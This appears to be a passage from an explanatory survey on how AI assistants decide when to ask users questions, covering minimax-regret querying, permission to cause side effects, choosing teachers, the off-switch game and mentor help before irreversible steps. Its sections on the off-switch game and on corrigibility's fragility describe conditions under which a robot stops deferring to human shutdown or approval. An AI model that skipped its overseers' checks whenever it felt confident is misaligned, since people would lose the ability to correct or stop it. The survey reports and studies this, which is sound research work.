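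Each unknown reward has a lower and an upper limit, and the assistant asks whether the reward is above the midpoint, so either answer halves the gap. Regan and Boutilier compared two ways to choose which reward to ask about. *Halve largest gap* picks the reward with the largest gap. *Current solution* multiplies each gap by how often the reward is collected by either the minimax regret policy or the rival policy that makes its regret largest, then picks the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy collects can't affect the present regret.

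They tested both methods on 20 random tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, so each task had 50 rewards. The current solution method reduced the minimax regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. It left 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the gaps, while the other method left 16% but reduced regret more slowly. Most rewards never came up in a question, and a few came up as many as eight times. An assistant can evidently find a very good policy without knowing much about its user.

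The second test allocated computing resources between two servers, a task with 90 states and 10 actions. Answers came from the servers instead of a human user, and each one required heavy simulation. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action. Questions chosen with a maximin policy instead of a minimax regret policy covered 68% of the combinations and worked less well.

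A hundred questions is a lot to ask a person. In the random tasks, the policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the rest proved that it was. An assistant that can tolerate some regret can stop asking as soon as the minimax regret over the remaining candidate rewards falls within its tolerance. But the tolerance also has to cover the total burden of the questions, and Regan and Boutilier count questions without weighing that burden. They also assume correct answers and leave noisy ones to future work.

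People may also confuse the reward for a step with the value of what it leads to. A user asked whether heating the oven is worth at least 2 might say yes because it leads to bread, although heating itself earns nothing. The assistant would then count the bread twice. Regan and Boutilier suggest asking people to compare whole courses of action, which avoids the confusion but takes more thought.

### Asking about side effects

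An assistant may also need to ask what it is allowed to disturb on the way to its goal. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require moving one of two boxes or opening a door, and the user hasn't said whether any of this is allowed. The robot must treat anything the user hasn't explicitly permitted as forbidden.

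The algorithm first removes questions about irrelevant features. Each possible set of prohibitions has a best permitted policy, and a feature is relevant only if one of these policies would change it. In the example, a third box and another door are irrelevant because none of these policies would change them. The relevant features are the carpet, two boxes and one door.

The robot can then interrupt the user once, to ask about at most $k$ features. Let $u(\Phi,C)$ be the value of the best permitted policy after asking about the features in $\Phi$, if $C$ is the set that the user really doesn't mind changing. The robot chooses $\Phi$ to minimise

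$$\max_{\Phi',\,C}\;\left[u(\Phi',C)-u(\Phi,C)\right]$$

This is minimax regret over questions instead of policies. It measures how much better another question of the same size could have turned out.

In tests on a grid with ten carpets, Zhang and colleagues compared the minimax question with one built up by a greedy method from the features of the most promising policies. The two did about equally well when $k$ was very small or close to the number of relevant features. The minimax question had its largest advantage when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. In a variant where the robot could also close a door behind it, the greedy method led it to use both its questions on the door, asking whether it could open the door and whether it could leave the door open, even though leaving it open would save only one step. With the minimax method, the robot asked about the door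 and the carpet.

In all these tests the robot already had one permitted route, so it did not have to ask. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, study the case where it must ask because it knows of no permitted route to the switch. Standing still would disturb nothing, but they require the robot to reach the goal. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user so.

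Suppose there are two routes. Both cross a hall carpet, and then one crosses a red rug and the other a blue rug. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that it may walk on the hall carpet and a 60% chance for each rug. It seems natural to start with a rug, since "yes" is more likely. But a "no" about the hall carpet rules out both routes at once. Starting there takes 1.7 questions on average:

$$1+0.5\,(1+0.4)=1.7$$

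The robot always asks about the hall first. If the hall is permitted, it asks about one rug, and if that rug is not permitted, it asks about the other. If it instead started with a rug and kept asking about the most probable route, it would need 2.24 questions on average.

The best order of questions depends on the probabilities. If the hall carpet is 90% likely to be fine and each rug only 10%, asking about the hall first takes 2.71 questions on average, while asking about the rugs first takes 2.09, because two refusals will probably settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues' best heuristic estimates how many questions remain before each of the two outcomes. In grids with 10 to 14 carpets, it used close to the optimal number of questions. Finding the optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than the heuristic took.

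Both methods assume that answers are truthful and that permission for one feature reveals nothing about another. In a real house, someone who forbids shoes on one rug probably forbids them on the next, so an assistant that made this inference would need to ask even fewer questions.

### Choosing whom to ask

Sometimes an assistant could ask any of several people. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, model an agent that at each step either acts or asks one of several teachers to compare two outcomes. The teachers have the same preferences, but some make more mistakes and some cost more to ask. The agent never sees the reward its actions earn, so it can learn about the reward only by asking.

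An assistant can sometimes learn more from a teacher who makes mistakes than from one who is always right. Suppose the assistant knows that the user prefers a loaf to focaccia, but not whether the difference in reward is 1 or 4. A perfect teacher says "loaf" in both cases. A teacher who errs more often when the difference is small might say "loaf" 62% of the time if it is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 4, so the assistant can use repeated answers to work out which it is.

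In one experiment, the agent recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors, one of whom answered at random. Freedman and colleagues compared their planning method with agents that asked only during the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, which resembles the usual way of training language models on human preferences. The planning agent asked less at the start, kept asking occasionally, and earned the highest discounted reward. If it could choose when to ask but not whom, it usually failed to identify the best conference. Increasing the penalty for asking made it ask less, learn more slowly and earn slightly less reward.

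Their second experiment gives weaker support for asking. The agent assigned vaccines in a simulated trial, and its teachers were COVID-19 tests with estimated prices of $1.20 for a symptom survey, $42 for an antigen test and $62 for a PCR test. An agent that never tested anyone and gave out treatments at random earned slightly more reward during the trial than the planning agent, but it never found out which vaccine worked best. The benefits of testing within the trial hardly covered the price of the tests, and most of the value would come afterwards. An assistant that considers only tonight's dinner will likewise undervalue questions whose answers would help with later dinners.

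The method keeps exact probabilities over a small table of possible rewards, so it is very different from a system whose reward model is a neural network.

### Asking for permission

An assistant can announce a plan and let the user stop it, instead of asking what the user wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that has three choices. It can act at once, which is worth $U$ to the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

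If the human allows the action with probability $\pi(U)$, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive. The gain is therefore never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as for any free and truthful information. The human stops the robot only when the action would have been bad, so the robot loses nothing by being stopped.

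Suppose the robot can bake a loaf, which is worth 10 if the user wants bread and −5 if the user wants pizza and has to clean up. At even odds, baking at once has an expected value of 2.5. Proposing the loaf first raises this to 5, because the user would stop the robot if they wanted pizza. A complete answer to "bread or pizza?" would be worth 10, because the robot could then make the right dish. Asking permission is the weaker kind of query because a veto prevents harm but leaves the user without dinner. It is still useful when the user would recognise a bad plan but couldn't easily describe a good one.

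### When deference stops paying

The gain from proposing depends on the user's judgement. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever dish they want, proposing the loaf at even odds is worth $5-7.5e$. This is better than baking at once if $e$ is below one third. If the robot is 90% sure the user wants bread, baking at once is worth 8.5 and proposing is worth $9-9.5e$, so the robot should propose only if $e$ is below about 5%. If the robot is certain of $U$, proposing to a user who makes mistakes can only reduce the expected reward.

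For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the human intervened at random. The other term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the slope $\pi'$, which measures how strongly the human's approval responds to how good the action is. The paper's example of a robot that shouldn't defer is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and whether the toddler pressed a big red button would have little to do with whether the car was driving badly.

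Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot defers more but achieves less when it is made less certain about the reward. The robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from.

The result also requires that interrupting the human doesn't reduce the reward. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to three assumptions can produce a robot that doesn't defer: that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that giving feedback doesn't reduce the reward. In the loaf example, a robot that assigns bread a probability $p$ above one third gains $5(1-p)$ from proposing. If the interruption reduces the reward by 1, the robot stops asking once $p$ passes 80%.

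This is reasonable if $p$ is right. If the robot is 99% sure for bad reasons, it calculates a gain of only 0.05 from asking and skips the question that could have corrected it. In an article summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, Carey objects that the off-switch guarantee relies on the whole prior and reward model being right. Carey would prefer systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that engineers have implemented one small, verified module correctly. The condition for a forced query falls between these two approaches in how much it assumes. It ignores the probabilities, so overconfidence can't stop the robot from asking, but it still fails if the true reward isn't among the candidates.

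A rational human can also lack information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that wants to run code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code was written for 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

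| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user's best rule is to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which earns the pair 1 on average. They average 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Both players want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational, so the assistant isn't being disobedient when it doesn't ask. Asking less often helps because the user can't see what they are approving.

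In this case, the assistant can solve the problem by asking a better question. If it says "This is legacy code. Shall I run it?", the user can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the user can safely make every decision if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But they also found cases in which giving the user more information, or allowing only limited communication, made the assistant defer less often in optimal play.

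### Asking a mentor before irreversible steps

An agent that has to learn its task from scratch may not be able to list the candidate rewards. It then faces what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them. Ordinary learning algorithms try everything and make up for their mistakes later, but here trying either action is irreversible.

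Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent consult a *mentor*. They score the agent by multiplying together its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. This standard is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. They show that in general any algorithm must either keep asking forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, the agent can ask less and less often while its regret approaches zero.

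Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent starts with no knowledge and cannot reset. It mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but when its situation is unlike any it has met before, it asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Under their assumptions, the share of steps on which it asks and its average regret per step both shrink towards zero. Regret here compares the agent with the mentor, so the agent isn't guaranteed to do better than a poor mentor.

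The guarantee weakens as states vary along more dimensions. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on total regret over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the bound on average regret per step is about 3% of the maximum reward per step for one dimension and 53% for ten.

Asking when a situation is unfamiliar also differs from asking when the candidate rewards disagree. An agent that asks only about unfamiliar situations can ask unnecessarily in a strange but harmless one, where every candidate favours the same step. It can also fail to ask in a familiar situation where the candidates disagree. For example, the kitchen looks the same every evening, so the agent would phone the user on the first evening, hear "bread", and bake a loaf on a later evening when the user wants pizza.
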